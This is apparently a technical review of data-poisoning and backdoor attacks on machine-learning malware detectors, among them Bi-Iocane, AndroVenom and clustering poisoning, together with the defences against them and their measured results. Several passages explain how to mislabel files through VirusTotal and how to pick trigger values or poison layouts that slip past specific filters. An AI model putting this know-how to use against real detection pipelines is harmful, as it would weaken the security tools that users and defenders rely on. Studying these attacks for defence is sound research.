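The 0.06% poisoning rate in the headline result of 92.08% covers only one target. The training set held the poison for all 60 targets at once, which made up 3.71% of it. Yang and colleagues also tested two targets individually, the WannaCry ransomware and a scanning program from the antivirus company Kaspersky. For each, 100 poisoned files fooled all eight detectors, and five poisoned files fooled at least half. This suggests that the low rate is enough by itself, at least for those two targets.

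The sample of sixty targets is also small, so each target changes a detector's result by 1.7 percentage points. One of the raw-byte detectors misclassified 97% of the targets with 25 poisoned files per target, 70% with 50 and 87% with 100. More poison should not make the attack weaker, so the figures for single detectors are probably quite noisy, while the averages are more reliable.

Ordinary testing would hardly have revealed the attack. The clean detectors had an average F1 score of 97.43%, and poisoning lowered the average by at most 0.15 percentage points in any setting.

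Yang and colleagues also tried six existing defences at the highest poisoning rate. Five discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class, and one divided the training data among several models that then voted. The most effective, which discarded files according to their training loss, reduced the 13-engine success rate from 92.08% to 82.14%, although the eight individual results for that defence average 82.9%. The five filters removed more files than the attacker had added, yet the attack still usually succeeded. They explain that these defences rely on poison looking abnormal in some way, while the variants used in the attack are valid programs that lie close to normal ones.

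### The check on VirusTotal

To test more than 13 engines, Yang and colleagues uploaded 30 altered benign files and 30 altered malware files, along with the originals, to VirusTotal, which uses 70 or more. After alteration, the average number of engines that flagged the benign files rose from 0 to 25.90, while the average for malware fell from 52.40 to 29.43.

A benign file with 26 detections would enter most training sets as malware, because it exceeds the thresholds in *MH-1M* and EMBER2024 and the threshold of about ten that Yang and colleagues consider common. Malware with 29 detections also exceeds these thresholds, so it would keep its correct label. The original EMBER required more than 40 detections, which would exclude a typical altered file of either kind.

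The real-world evidence is therefore stronger for defaming benign software than for hiding malware, although evasion succeeded more often in the training experiments. Once the 13-engine labels had flipped, evasion succeeded against 96.66% of its targets and defamation against 87.50%. Yang and colleagues think defamation did worse because reversing many engines' verdicts took larger changes, which moved the poison further from the target. For evasion, the hard part is getting the false label. They estimate that covering about 70 engines would still change only a tiny part of each file, but they did not test this.

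### AndroVenom

*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) describes AndroVenom, an Android predecessor of Bi-Iocane. The attack makes antivirus products flag a harmless app by adding a small item that they already recognise as malicious. The item goes into a part of the app that three widely used feature extractors skip. In a detector built on any of these extractors, the altered app and the original therefore have identical features but different labels.

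AndroVenom's poison samples are clustered even more tightly than Bi-Iocane's, but the attack fails if the defender's features cover the part of the app that the attacker used. Bi-Iocane doesn't have this limitation. AndroVenom is also limited to getting benign apps labeled as malware, and can't get malware labeled as benign.

Lan and colleagues uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal, which flagged every one, with an average of 13 detections from 62 engines. Rebuilding an app changes the file and could trigger detections by itself, so as a control they unpacked and rebuilt more than 20,000 apps without adding anything malicious. No engine flagged any of them. Together with the Windows results, this is good evidence that outsiders can get harmless files labelled as malicious.

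The effect on trained detectors varied much more. Lan and colleagues first tried an indiscriminate attack, relabelling randomly chosen benign apps in a collection of 40,000. They set each detector's threshold to allow false alarms on 0.1% of benign apps, then measured how much malware it caught. With 1% of the training set poisoned, a neural network's detection rate fell from 55% to 43%, while that of boosted trees trained on the same features fell from 85% to 84%. With 10% poisoned, the neural network caught 6% of malware and the boosted trees caught 77%. At most, the neural network's results support the paper's warning that 1% is enough to make detectors unusable, and that network missed almost half of all malware even before poisoning.

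Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, found that altered benign files reduced the performance of a poisoned Windows malware detector more than altered malware did.

AndroVenom's targeted version resembles Bi-Iocane more closely. Lan and colleagues added slightly different copies of the TikTok app to the training set, all labelled malicious. Five copies, or 0.015% of the training set, were enough to make three kinds of classifier block TikTok when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms. At the stricter limit of 0.1%, the attack succeeded only about half the time against boosted trees with 10 or 50 copies, and less often against the other two classifiers. Five copies per target also worked against Bi-Iocane's detectors a little more than half the time, so the TikTok result is plausible, but a test on one app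 can't show how often the attack would work on others.

### From the laboratory to a company's training set

No one in these experiments retrained a deployed detector on poisoned files that had arrived through its normal supply. Lan and colleagues uploaded only a few altered apps, to avoid contaminating public datasets, and had VirusTotal delete them afterwards. They simulated the poisoning itself, and for TikTok they changed lists of features instead of building real apps. Yang and colleagues put their poisoned files directly into the training set.

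A real collection process could disrupt the attack by taking in only some of the variants, or by recognising them as near-copies and keeping one. With five variants per target instead of 100, Bi-Iocane's average success against 13-engine labels would be 56% rather than 92%. Antivirus companies might also correct a false verdict before the defender collects the label, which is a good reason to wait and scan again, as EMBER2024's creators did. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither duplicate checks nor later rescans. They recommend limiting how many similar files can enter a training set, or how much weight those files get.

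It is also unclear how the attack scales with the size of the training set. If it needs a fixed share of the training files, such as 0.06% for one target, a company that trains on 100 million files would have to take in about 60,000 variants. If only the clean files near the target matter, as in the local-majority example, a few hundred might be enough. Neither team varied the size of the training set in its targeted experiments, so their results don't show which is correct.

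### Poison that joins separate groups

Security analysts also use clustering to sort malware into families without labels. Poisoning this process requires a different arrangement of poison samples. *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014) attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by what it does when it runs. The attack targeted single-linkage clustering, which merges two groups whenever their closest members are near enough to each other.

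Suppose that two malware families have 50 members each, that their closest members are 10 units apart, and that a clustering method joins any points within 3 units of each other. The method keeps the families separate. If an attacker adds three evenly spaced points across the gap, each step is 2.5 units and all 103 points become one group. Three copies of a single point in the middle would not join the families, because the copies would be 5 units from the nearest member of each. Such copies can still sway a classifier by adding weight in one place.

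Biggio and colleagues measured the damage by comparing which pairs of clean samples end up in the same group before and after the attack. Write $Y$ for a table with one row per sample and one column per group, with a 1 where the sample belongs to the group and a 0 elsewhere. Then $YY^\top$ has a 1 for every pair in the same group, and the distance between the two results is

$$d=\lVert YY^\top-Y'Y'^\top\rVert_F$$

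where $Y'$ is the table for the same clean samples after poisoning, and the subscript means the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the example, the merger changes 2,500 pairs. Each pair appears twice, so $d=\sqrt{5000}$, or about 71.

The attacker adds extra actions to malware without removing its original behaviour. In the experiments, poison amounting to 3% of the samples could completely disrupt the tool's grouping of malware. This was a worst case, in which the attacker knew the data, the features and the tool's settings. Malware collections come from public analysis services, so an attacker could realistically control a small share of the samples, even if knowing that much is unrealistic.

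The result also matters to defenders who use clustering to find poison, because an attacker can try to corrupt the clusters themselves. The defence Severi and colleagues published in 2024 uses density-based clustering, which should be harder to corrupt with a thin chain of points, because such a chain is not dense.

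## Experiments on finding and removing poisoned clusters

Searching for dense groups can find clustered poison that filters for isolated points miss, but legitimate threat data also contains many dense groups. In the Android malware data used in *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), 13 of the 400 families supplied 80% of the samples, and members of a family tend to resemble one another. Network traffic is also repetitive, because the same machines contact the same servers all day.

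In 2020 Severi and colleagues measured how much harm it can do to mistake groups of benign files for poison. They added 6,000 poisoned files to EMBER's 300,000 benign training files and clustered the files on the 32 most important features with HDBSCAN, a density-based method. They then removed files from each cluster with a probability that depended on how clearly the cluster stood apart. When the trigger used rare values and the detector was a set of boosted trees, this removed 3,825 poisoned files and 102,251 clean ones, a third of the benign data. The retrained detector caught 74% of malware with the trigger, up from 59%.

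For a neural network, the same search lowered the detection rate from 41% to 35%. It removed half the poisoned files (3,075) but also nearly half the clean ones (137,597), so the poisoned share of the benign-labelled files fell only from 2.0% to 1.8%.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues introduced activation clustering in 2018 to find backdoors in neural networks. It compares samples by their activations, the numbers that the units in the network's last hidden layer output for each sample, instead of by their raw features. A clean sample's activations reflect the features of its class, while a poisoned sample's also reflect the trigger, so the two kinds of sample should form separate groups.

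For each class, the defender collects the activations, condenses them to ten numbers per sample and splits the samples into two groups with k-means, which places two centres and assigns each sample to the nearer one. Poison is usually a minority, so a class looks suspicious if the smaller group holds less than 35% of its samples. It also looks suspicious if the groups are well separated. The silhouette score measures this separation. For one sample it is

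$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance to the other samples in its own group and $b$ is the average distance to the samples in the other group. A sample with $a=2$ and $b=5$ scores 0.6. An average score above roughly 0.10 to 0.15 counts as a warning.

*Jigsaw Puzzle* tested this on an Android malware detector. The attacker wanted the detector to miss one malware family, and poisoned 0.1% of the benign samples and none of the malware. In tests with three target families, the malware class always split into groups of 4% and 96%, with a silhouette score of about 0.35. Both warning signs pointed to poison in the malware class, which had none. In the benign class, the signs had little to do with the poison. For one target family, the smaller group made up 32% of the benign class in the clean dataset and 44% in the poisoned one, so the size rule flagged only the clean dataset.

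One likely reason, according to *Jigsaw Puzzle*, is the variety within each class. Activation clustering assumes that the clean samples of a class are hard to separate, but "benign software" covers games, drivers and much else. The network can respond to those differences more strongly than to a trigger.

Deleting the smaller group would remove 4% of the genuine malware, possibly including whole families. In the benign class, the smaller group held at least 26% of the poisoned dataset. Even if it contained all the poison, deleting it would remove more than 250 clean files for each poisoned one. The test used the attack's standard settings, so an adaptive attacker might do even better.

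### Spectral signatures and isolation forests

Tran, Li and Madry proposed spectral signatures, also in 2018. As the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) explains, the method looks for a single direction along which poisoned samples separate from clean ones. If $h(x)$ is a sample's list of activations and $\bar h$ is the average for its class, the defender finds the direction $v$ in which the activations vary most and gives each sample the score

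$$\left((h(x)-\bar h)^\top v\right)^2$$

The defender then discards the samples with the highest scores and retrains.

This works if the poison causes much of the variation, which it may not do in raw file features. Suppose 1,000 benign files vary in size with a variance of 100, and 20 poisoned files of ordinary size lie 6 units from the mean in another feature. The sum of squared deviations is about 100,000 for size and only 720 for the poison's feature. The direction $v$ therefore points along file size, and the filter discards unusually large and small files but keeps the poison. A neural network's activations may avoid this problem, because training can make the network respond strongly to the trigger, but boosted trees have no hidden layer from which to take activations.

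In 2020, Severi and colleagues adapted the method by applying it to the 32 most important features and removing the top 15% of benign-labelled files. A random 15% would contain about 900 of the 6,000 poisoned files. On boosted trees, the filter removed 961 or 962 poisoned files when the trigger used rare values and 328 when it used a combination common in benign software. It therefore did no better than chance, and it removed 45,000 clean files each time. In tests by Yang and colleagues, spectral signatures also did little against Bi-Iocane, reducing its average success against 13-engine labels only from 92% to 87%.

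Isolation Forest, a general outlier detector, did much better. It splits the data at random values of random features until each point is alone, then flags the points that needed few splits. Using the same 32 features, it caught all 6,000 poisoned files with rare trigger values but also removed between 11,000 and 15,400 clean files. Even a dense cluster can look isolated because each tree usually uses only a small random sample of the data, in which the cluster may shrink to a few points in an otherwise empty region.

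Isolation Forest's success depended as much on the trigger as on the features. When Severi and colleagues ran it on all of EMBER's features, it found only about 1% of the poison. Even when they ran it on the 32 features, it found only 204 of the 6,000 files whose trigger blended in with benign software.

### Ordinary values in the trigger

Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, tested this weakness more systematically. They fixed the trigger's features and varied only their values. They trained boosted trees on a fifth of the labelled EMBER data from 2018 and a fifth of EMBER2024's 64-bit Windows files, with 1% poison. The table shows results for poison made from the benign files that most resembled malware. Attack success is the rate without any filter, and the last two columns give the share of poison that Isolation Forest caught.

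| Trigger values | Attack success, 2018 | Attack success, 2024 | Caught, 2018 | Caught, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 97.9% | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| High but normal values (95th percentile) | 93.7% | 92.7% | 6.3% | 29.1% |
| Low-influence values that occur together | 79.3% | 98.9% | 1.1% | 10.3% |
| Combinations from benign files | 86.9% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 2.6% |

An attacker who replaces rare trigger values with high but normal ones lowers the attack's success rate by only four to six percentage points and hides most of the poison. The poisoned files still form a cluster because they share the same trigger values, but the cluster is no longer in an empty region.

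HDBSCAN's detection rate fell less than the other filters' when the trigger values were less conspicuous. It caught 64% to 77% of the poison with the two most conspicuous kinds of trigger value, and 27% to 44% with the values in the table's second and third rows. Spectral signatures caught 59% to 98% and 1% to 10%, respectively. The high end is far better than in the 2020 study. This may be because Utomo and colleagues first put the features on a common scale, which would stop a single widely varying feature from dominating, but the two studies also differ in other ways.

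These attackers chose values that looked ordinary but did not tune them to any one filter. The triggers existed only as numbers, so some might be impossible to build into a working program. The attack depended heavily on which benign files carried the trigger. With randomly chosen files, no trigger in the EMBER2024 tests succeeded more than 17.4% of the time. Utomo and colleagues did not publish how many clean files the filters removed, so the effect on rare software is unknown.

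### A defence that combines density with loss

The 2024 defence by Severi and colleagues uses density only to form clusters. It then evaluates each cluster by how well a model trained on other data fits it, and it needs no trusted dataset.

The defender first fits a decision tree to part of the data and ranks the features by how well they separate malicious from benign samples. An effective trigger usually needs influential features, so the defender keeps only the top 4 of about 1,150 features for network traffic and the top 16 of 2,351 for Windows files. This also removes the many unrelated features that made triggered files look far apart.

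Next, the defender clusters the benign-labelled points with OPTICS, which orders points by how closely packed they are. It can find both tight and loose clusters, and the defender doesn't have to specify how many there are. The defender assumes that the largest cluster, which usually contains at least half the training set, is clean. The defender trains a model on that cluster and all the malicious-labelled data, then calculates the model's average loss on each remaining cluster. For a benign-labelled file, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the model's predicted probability that the file is benign. A loss of 0.3 means a probability of 74%, and a loss of 2.4 means 9%.

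The defender adds the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss to the trusted data, retrains the model and scores the remaining clusters again, repeating this until 80% of the clusters have been added. Clean clusters should become easier to fit as the trusted data grow more varied, while a poisoned cluster should keep its high loss because no clean data resemble it.

Suppose there are five clusters of benign-labelled files and the defender adds one per round.

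| Cluster | Files | Loss, round 1 | Loss, round 2 | Loss, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, office software | 600 | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| B, games | 200 | 0.3 | Trusted | Trusted |
| C, printer drivers | 120 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Trusted |
| D, poisoned files | 50 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| E, laboratory software | 30 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

After the first round, the laboratory software has a slightly higher loss than the poison. But it resembles the games and drivers in some ways, so its loss falls as the defender adds them to the trusted data. The defender adds the laboratory software after round 3 and stops with four of the five clusters trusted and only the poison left out.

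If the laboratory software resembled nothing else, its loss would stay at 2.6. The defender would then add the poison, whose loss is 2.4, and leave out 30 genuine files. High loss means a cluster differs from the trusted data, and rare software can differ from it as much as poison does.

The defender can either remove the remaining clusters (filtering) or keep them but overwrite their most important features with values drawn at random from the trusted data (patching). Patching should destroy the trigger while preserving what the model can learn from the other features.

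Severi and colleagues also tried a more direct check. In one experiment with about 700 clusters, they trained a separate model with each cluster added to the trusted data. The poisoned cluster's loss stayed high unless the model had trained on that cluster. The check often identified the poison, but it required training one model per cluster, and some experiments had more than 1,000 clusters.

### Results on botnet traffic

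Severi and colleagues tested the defence on the CTU-13 traffic recordings, using the trigger attack they had published in 2023. These results are for boosted trees, averaged over ten runs. The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the training set.

| Poison | Success, undefended | Success, filtering | Success, patching | F1, filtering | F1, patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.70% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 85.93% | 90.61% |
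| 0.5% | 85.80% | 6.45% | 10.95% | 94.84% | 93.19% |
| 1% | 88.45% | 0.15% | 9.75% | 95.43% | 93.37% |
| 2% | 85.75% | 0.00% | 9.30% | 87.13% | 92.64% |
| 5% | 79.90% | 0.00% | 10.95% | 96.50% | 95.27% |

Filtering nearly eliminated the attack, but its effect on the F1 score varied across poisoning rates. The clean boosted trees in the 2023 study had an F1 score of 95.9%. The filtered detectors scored about the same at some rates and almost ten points lower at others. The false positive rate, the share of benign points that the detector calls malicious, ranged from 0.02% to 0.21% with filtering and from 0% to 0.08% with patching. At a million benign points a day, the highest rates would produce 2,100 false alarms a day with filtering and 800 with patching.

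Patching had a higher average F1 score than filtering, but filtering scored higher at three of the five rates. Patching's main benefit was avoiding filtering's two bad results, at 0.1% and 2%, where the filter had probably removed useful benign traffic.

The defence failed on a neural network. With 80% of the clusters included, the F1 score was 46% to 65%, and 11% to 32% of the poison got through. The success rates of 0% to 6.45% therefore hold only for boosted trees, even though the method can run with any classifier.

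Severi and colleagues also tried a stealthier trigger that used a statistical model of the traffic to imitate its normal patterns. Between 31% and 65% of that poison ended up in the trusted data. They report that the attack's success remained limited, but this attack was also weaker without a defence, with a success rate of 30% to 62%.

To lose less clean data, they tried a different rule for choosing suspicious clusters. A poisoned cluster's loss should drop sharply once the model trains on it, so this rule flags clusters whose loss falls much further than usual. Filtering this way kept the F1 score at about 97% and the false positive rate at or below 0.01%. But with filtering and at least 0.5% poison, the ordinary trigger still succeeded 30% to 53% of the time.

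### Results on Windows files

Severi and colleagues trained boosted trees on a tenth of EMBER's labelled training files. The figures below are averages over two runs for each of two trigger methods, both of which choose each feature's value separately.

| Poison | Success, undefended | Success, filtering | Success, patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24.53% | 6.19% | 25.66% |
| 1% | 34.27% | 7.04% | 25.13% |
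| 2% | 59.42% | 20.98% | 68.18% |
| 4% | 98.67% | 6.22% | Not reported |

Filtering helped at every poisoning rate, but the results varied, with 21% at 2% poison. With so few runs, it is hard to tell whether that rate is unusually difficult or one run went badly.

Patching made the attack more successful at two of the three rates. When the defender chose clusters by their change in loss, patching did even worse against a trigger that imitated benign files. At 1% poison, the attack's success rate rose from 9% without a defence to 36% with patching. Severi and colleagues don't explain this. One possibility is that random patching produces examples labelled benign with feature combinations that no real program has, which trains the detector to accept odd files in general.

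The change-in-loss rule worked best here, although it had let a lot of poison through in the traffic data. Combined with filtering, it kept attack success between 5.6% and 7.0% for the triggers in the table and below 2% for the imitative one. A defender who doesn't know what poison to expect would have trouble choosing between the two rules from these results.

Filtering left a false positive rate of 2.0% to 2.1%, compared with about 1.65% after patching, a difference of roughly 40 false alarms per 10,000 harmless programs. Severi and colleagues acknowledge that discarding whole clusters may hurt the model on uncommon samples. The F1 score stayed at about 98%, but it would change little even if the detector misclassified most rare software, because such software makes up so little of a test set.

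### The assumptions behind the defence

The defence clusters only benign-labelled files and trains every model on all the malicious-labelled ones. This suits clean-label attacks, where the poison is benign software. But AndroVenom and the defamation version of Bi-Iocane put harmless programs into the training set with malicious labels, and the defence would keep them all. These programs could also cause the defender to discard genuine copies of them, because a model that has learned to classify a program as malicious gives its genuine copies a high loss.

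Bi-Iocane's evasion version should be easier to catch because it places a tight group of mislabelled malware among the benign files. This is a guess, since both attacks appeared after the 2024 experiments.

The defense also assumes that the poison is a small minority of the training set. Severi and colleagues tested up to 5% poison for traffic and 4% for files, and few attackers could outnumber a cluster that contains half the training set. It would be easier to place the poison inside that cluster, which an attacker could do with a trigger made of common benign values. The defender accepts everything in the largest cluster without checking its loss.

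The defence also depends on the trigger using important features. Severi and colleagues describe an adaptive attacker who mixes important features with unimportant ones, so that the poison no longer clusters in the few features that the defender examines. They expect this mixing to also weaken the attack, but they did not test it. The attacker might compensate by adding more poison, so the lack of a test is a large gap in the evidence.

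### Curie and mislabelled points

If the poison carries wrong labels, the defender can look for points whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours. Laishram and Phoha (2016), in *Curie*, used this idea to protect support vector machines. Their method condenses the features, groups the points with DBSCAN (another density-based clustering method) and then adds the label as an extra coordinate. The score of a point $x$ is its average squared distance to the other points in its cluster:

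$$d(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{z\in S}\left(\lVert x-z\rVert^2+\omega^2\,(y_x-y_z)^2\right)$$

Here $S$ contains the other points, $y$ is 0 or 1 depending on the label, and $\omega$ is the weight given to a difference in label. In practice, Laishram and Phoha compared each point with ten random members of its cluster and discarded points whose scores were more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average.

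Suppose a cluster has 90 clean points labelled 0 and 10 poisoned points labelled 1, the squared distance between any two points is about 4, and $\omega=10$. A clean point has a different label from 10 of the other 99 points and scores about 14. A poisoned point has a different label from 90 of the other 99 and scores about 95.

With 40 clean points and 60 poisoned ones, the clean points score about 65 and the poisoned ones about 44, so the clean points look more suspicious. A poisoned cluster that outnumbers the clean points around it, and so changes a flexible classifier's predictions there, can therefore evade Curie too. If the poison forms its own cluster in an empty region, all its labels agree and the extra coordinate has no effect. Clean-label poison also has no wrong labels for Curie to find.

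Laishram and Phoha tested Curie against the gradient-based attack that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov published in 2012, using 2,500 images of handwritten 0s and 1s. Poison equal to 5% of the clean set lowered a linear support vector machine's accuracy from 99.2% to 85.1%. With Curie, accuracy was 99.0%, the same as when Curie screened unpoisoned data. Curie worked well with the weight $\omega$ between 100 and 5,000, but accuracy fell to 91.7% at 10,000. Laishram and Phoha's claim that the method is not very sensitive to the weight therefore holds only within limits.

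Curie was not tested against an adaptive attacker. Its developers thought such an attacker would have to evade Curie and poison the classifier with the same points, and they knew of no attack that did both. Koh and colleagues later built attacks that passed other filters while doing serious damage, though they did not test Curie. Curie would also tend to discard genuine samples with unusual labels, such as malware that closely resembles ordinary software, because their labels differ from their neighbours' just as those of poisoned samples do.

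### Four defences against Beta Poisoning

Beta Poisoning places mislabelled points in tight groups near the mean of the class they imitate. Gulciftci and Gursoy built four defences based on this pattern.

The proximity defence reverses the usual neighbour filter and flags points that are unusually close to their neighbours. The neighbourhood defence compares the majority label among a point's nearest neighbours with the majority label in a group twice as large. Around a poisoned point, the nearest neighbours are mostly poison, but the wider group may be mostly clean points with the other label. The mean-distance defence flags points with one label that lie within a set distance of the other class's mean. The clustering defence measures the same distances, groups them with k-means and flags the nearest group.

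The attack was a fifth the size of the data set, apparently counting only the clean data. The table lists precision (the share of flagged points that were poison), then recall (the share of the poison that the defence flagged).

| Defence | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.97 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.55 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.98 | 0.39 / 0.95 |
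| Clustering | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| Mean distance | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.98 |

These scores are close to a best case. Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy, but a defender could not calculate that accuracy without already knowing which points were poison. For the proximity defence, the best distance threshold was between 3 and 5, and results worsened outside that range. To use the clustering and mean-distance defences, a defender must also know which class the attacker is imitating.

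The high poisoning rate also helps the proximity defence, which by default averages each point's distance to the nearest 10% of the dataset. With this much poison, a poisoned point's neighbours can all be poisoned too. At a rate of 1%, at least nine in ten would be clean, so the poison would stand out much less.

On threat data, the proximity defence would probably flag large malware families, because their members also lie close together. It would spare isolated rare samples, which the loss-based defence of 2024 tends to discard. The neighbourhood defence already flagged many clean images. Gulciftci and Gursoy attribute this mainly to points near the decision boundary. The clustering defence could delete genuine samples even from clean data, because some group is always nearest to the other class's mean. Gulciftci and Gursoy report no test without poison.

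They leave adaptive attackers to future work. An attacker could spread the points out or move them past the mean of the imitated class. The midpoint example showed that moving them past the mean can even increase the damage, so an attacker might avoid the mean-distance defence without weakening the attack, as long as no other filter caught the more distant points.

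## Experiments on training that limits the harm of undetected poison

When a filter misses a poisoned cluster and the classifier trains on it, a defender can still limit the damage by restricting how much any one sample or contributor can affect the final verdict. Granziol's gradient penalty is meant to do this by smoothing the whole model. Other defenders test how new data affects accuracy, train many models that vote, or repair a model after training.

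### Rejecting data that lowers accuracy

The screening test that Nelson and colleagues tried on SpamBayes is now known as "reject on negative impact". The defender rejects any sample that lowers accuracy on trusted data by more than a set amount. Dictionary emails failed the test because each one noticeably lowered accuracy by itself.

Poisoned files in a cluster may do damage only together. Suppose a detector decides by local majority, a spot in feature space holds 10 clean files labelled benign, and an attacker submits 30 poisoned files there labelled malicious. Adding any one of the 30 to the clean data leaves a benign majority of 10 to 1, so a test of each file's individual effect passes them all. Removing any one from the full dataset doesn't change the verdict either, because malicious labels still outnumber benign ones 29 to 10.

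A defender who tests all 30 files as a batch would see the changed verdict only if the trusted data include a file from the affected spot. If one file in 1,000 falls there, a trusted set of 500 files has a 61% chance of containing none. If it contains one, accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for normal variation between training runs.

Rejecting a batch of 1,000 files to stop 30 poisoned ones also discards 970 clean files. Testing files one at a time avoids that loss, but would require training 600,000 models for a dataset the size of EMBER.

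*Robust ML model ensembles via risk-driven anti-clustering of training data* (Mauri, Apolloni and Damiani, 2023) describes a variant by Paudice and colleagues that keeps the harmful samples but gives each one the most common label among its nearest neighbours. That should work for isolated wrong labels, but in a cluster most of a poisoned file's neighbours are poisoned too, so the file would keep its wrong label.

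### Voting among models trained on separate parts

Partition aggregation needs no trusted data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into $k$ parts, trains a separate model on each part and classifies each new file by a vote of the models. A hash function, which turns a sample into a number by a fixed rule, determines the part each sample goes into. Adding or deleting one training sample therefore changes only one part and can change at most one vote.

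Suppose 250 models vote 180 to 70 that a file is malicious. Each altered part can at worst move one vote from "malicious" to "benign", which narrows the lead by two. After 54 such changes the vote is 126 to 124 and the verdict stands. After 55 it is a tie, and after 56 the verdict flips. In general, if the winning class has $n_1$ votes and the other has $n_2$, the verdict survives any change to

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

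parts, where $t$ is 0 if a tie goes to the winning class and 1 if it doesn't. The brackets mean rounding down. The example gives 55 or 54.

The guarantee holds for any poison, clustered or not, even if the attacker knows the hash function. It covers 54 added files but only 27 edited ones, because editing a file can remove it from one part and add the new version to another.

The hash must depend only on the sample itself. If the defender assigned samples to parts in turn as they arrived, one extra sample at the start would shift every later sample into another part and could affect every vote. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the samples in each part and fix the random seed. Otherwise, a model's vote could change even if its data did not.

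*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. This condition can fail in malware detection. Ho, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems*, found that malware carrying a trigger often evaded detectors trained without any poison. If most of the 250 models would classify such a file as benign even without poisoning, the guarantee applies to that wrong classification.

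### How much the guarantee covers and costs

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and photographs of German traffic signs. The third column below gives the number of training images that can be added or deleted with half the test images still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Parts | Guaranteed changes | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
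|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| Digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | None | 44.52% | 23.20% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.90% | 35.64% |

The 509 digits are 0.85% of the clean training set, while the nine CIFAR-10 images are only 0.018%. Networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 commonly classify more than 90% of images correctly, so even that small guarantee lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Splitting the data into more parts raises the highest possible guarantee, which is half the number of parts, but leaves each model with less data. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 lowered both accuracy and the guarantee.

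Training 1,200 models is practical. For digit classification, it took about 0.33 minutes per model, or 6.6 hours in total on one graphics processor, and a defender can train the models in parallel. Running all 1,200 on every file a customer opens would be harder to justify.

A version for label-flipping attacks does much better. It splits only the labels into separate parts, and every model learns from all the images without their labels. With 1,000 parts, this version tolerated 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 at 89.02% accuracy. But its guarantee holds only if the attacker does nothing but relabel samples already in the dataset, so it doesn't cover Bi-Iocane and AndroVenom, which add new files.

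Severi and colleagues argued in 2024 that certified defences reduce accuracy too much for security products, which can tolerate very few false alarms, and that malicious samples are often too scarce to divide among many models. They cite nine insertions as the result for splitting CIFAR-10 into 250 parts, but nine is the result for 50 parts. The result for 250 is five, which strengthens their argument.

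Accuracy would probably fall most for rare software. If the training set contains ten versions of a specialist laboratory program, at most ten of the 250 models are trained on one, and the rest have to classify the program based on unrelated files.

Some of this drawback may be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that, if the conjecture is true, partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as each model learns from as few examples as any method could. In the earlier case of a million files, one in 1,000 falls in the target's spot. Splitting the files into 1,000 parts gives about 632 parts at least one clean file from that spot. If the models trained on those parts vote correctly and the rest don't, the vote is 632 to 368 and withstands about 130 poisoned files. Under the conjecture, no defence could withstand more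 than roughly 1,000.

Later work has narrowed the gap a little. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each sample to train several models in a planned pattern, which gives the models more data but still limits how many votes one sample can affect. Severi and colleagues call the improvement modest.

### Keeping a cluster within one vote

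An ordinary hash scatters a cluster across many parts. Bi-Iocane used up to 100 slightly different variants per target, and 100 files distributed at random would reach about 83 of 250 parts, more than the 54 in the example, so the guarantee would no longer apply. Splitting also leaves few clean files from the target's neighbourhood in each part, so a single variant may be enough to give the poison a local majority.

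The defender could instead assign whole groups of files to the same part. If the hash uses the contributor's identity, everything one contributor submits goes into one part and can change only one vote. By the same arithmetic, the guarantee then holds against 54 malicious contributors, however many files each sends. An attacker could get around this by opening many accounts. The defender also needs to know who submitted each file, and EMBER2024's records don't include that.

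Grouping near-duplicates would work without identities but is harder to do safely. In a clustering algorithm, each file's group depends partly on the other files, so one added file can merge two groups and move many samples to a different part, which breaks the guarantee. The defender would need a fingerprint that depends only on the file and is the same for most near-copies. Some variants would still get different fingerprints, and unrelated programs that share a trigger would scatter completely across the parts because they are not near-duplicates.

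Grouping also confines genuine clusters to one part of the training data. If that part holds all versions of a malware family, only one model learns to recognise the family, and the other 249 may outvote it. Splitting by contributor avoids much of this problem when many contributors report the same family.

No one appears to have tested either kind of grouping on a malware classifier. The closest experiment is in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2025), which compares sending suspicious points to a single model in a voting group, a method called "Sink", with spreading them evenly.

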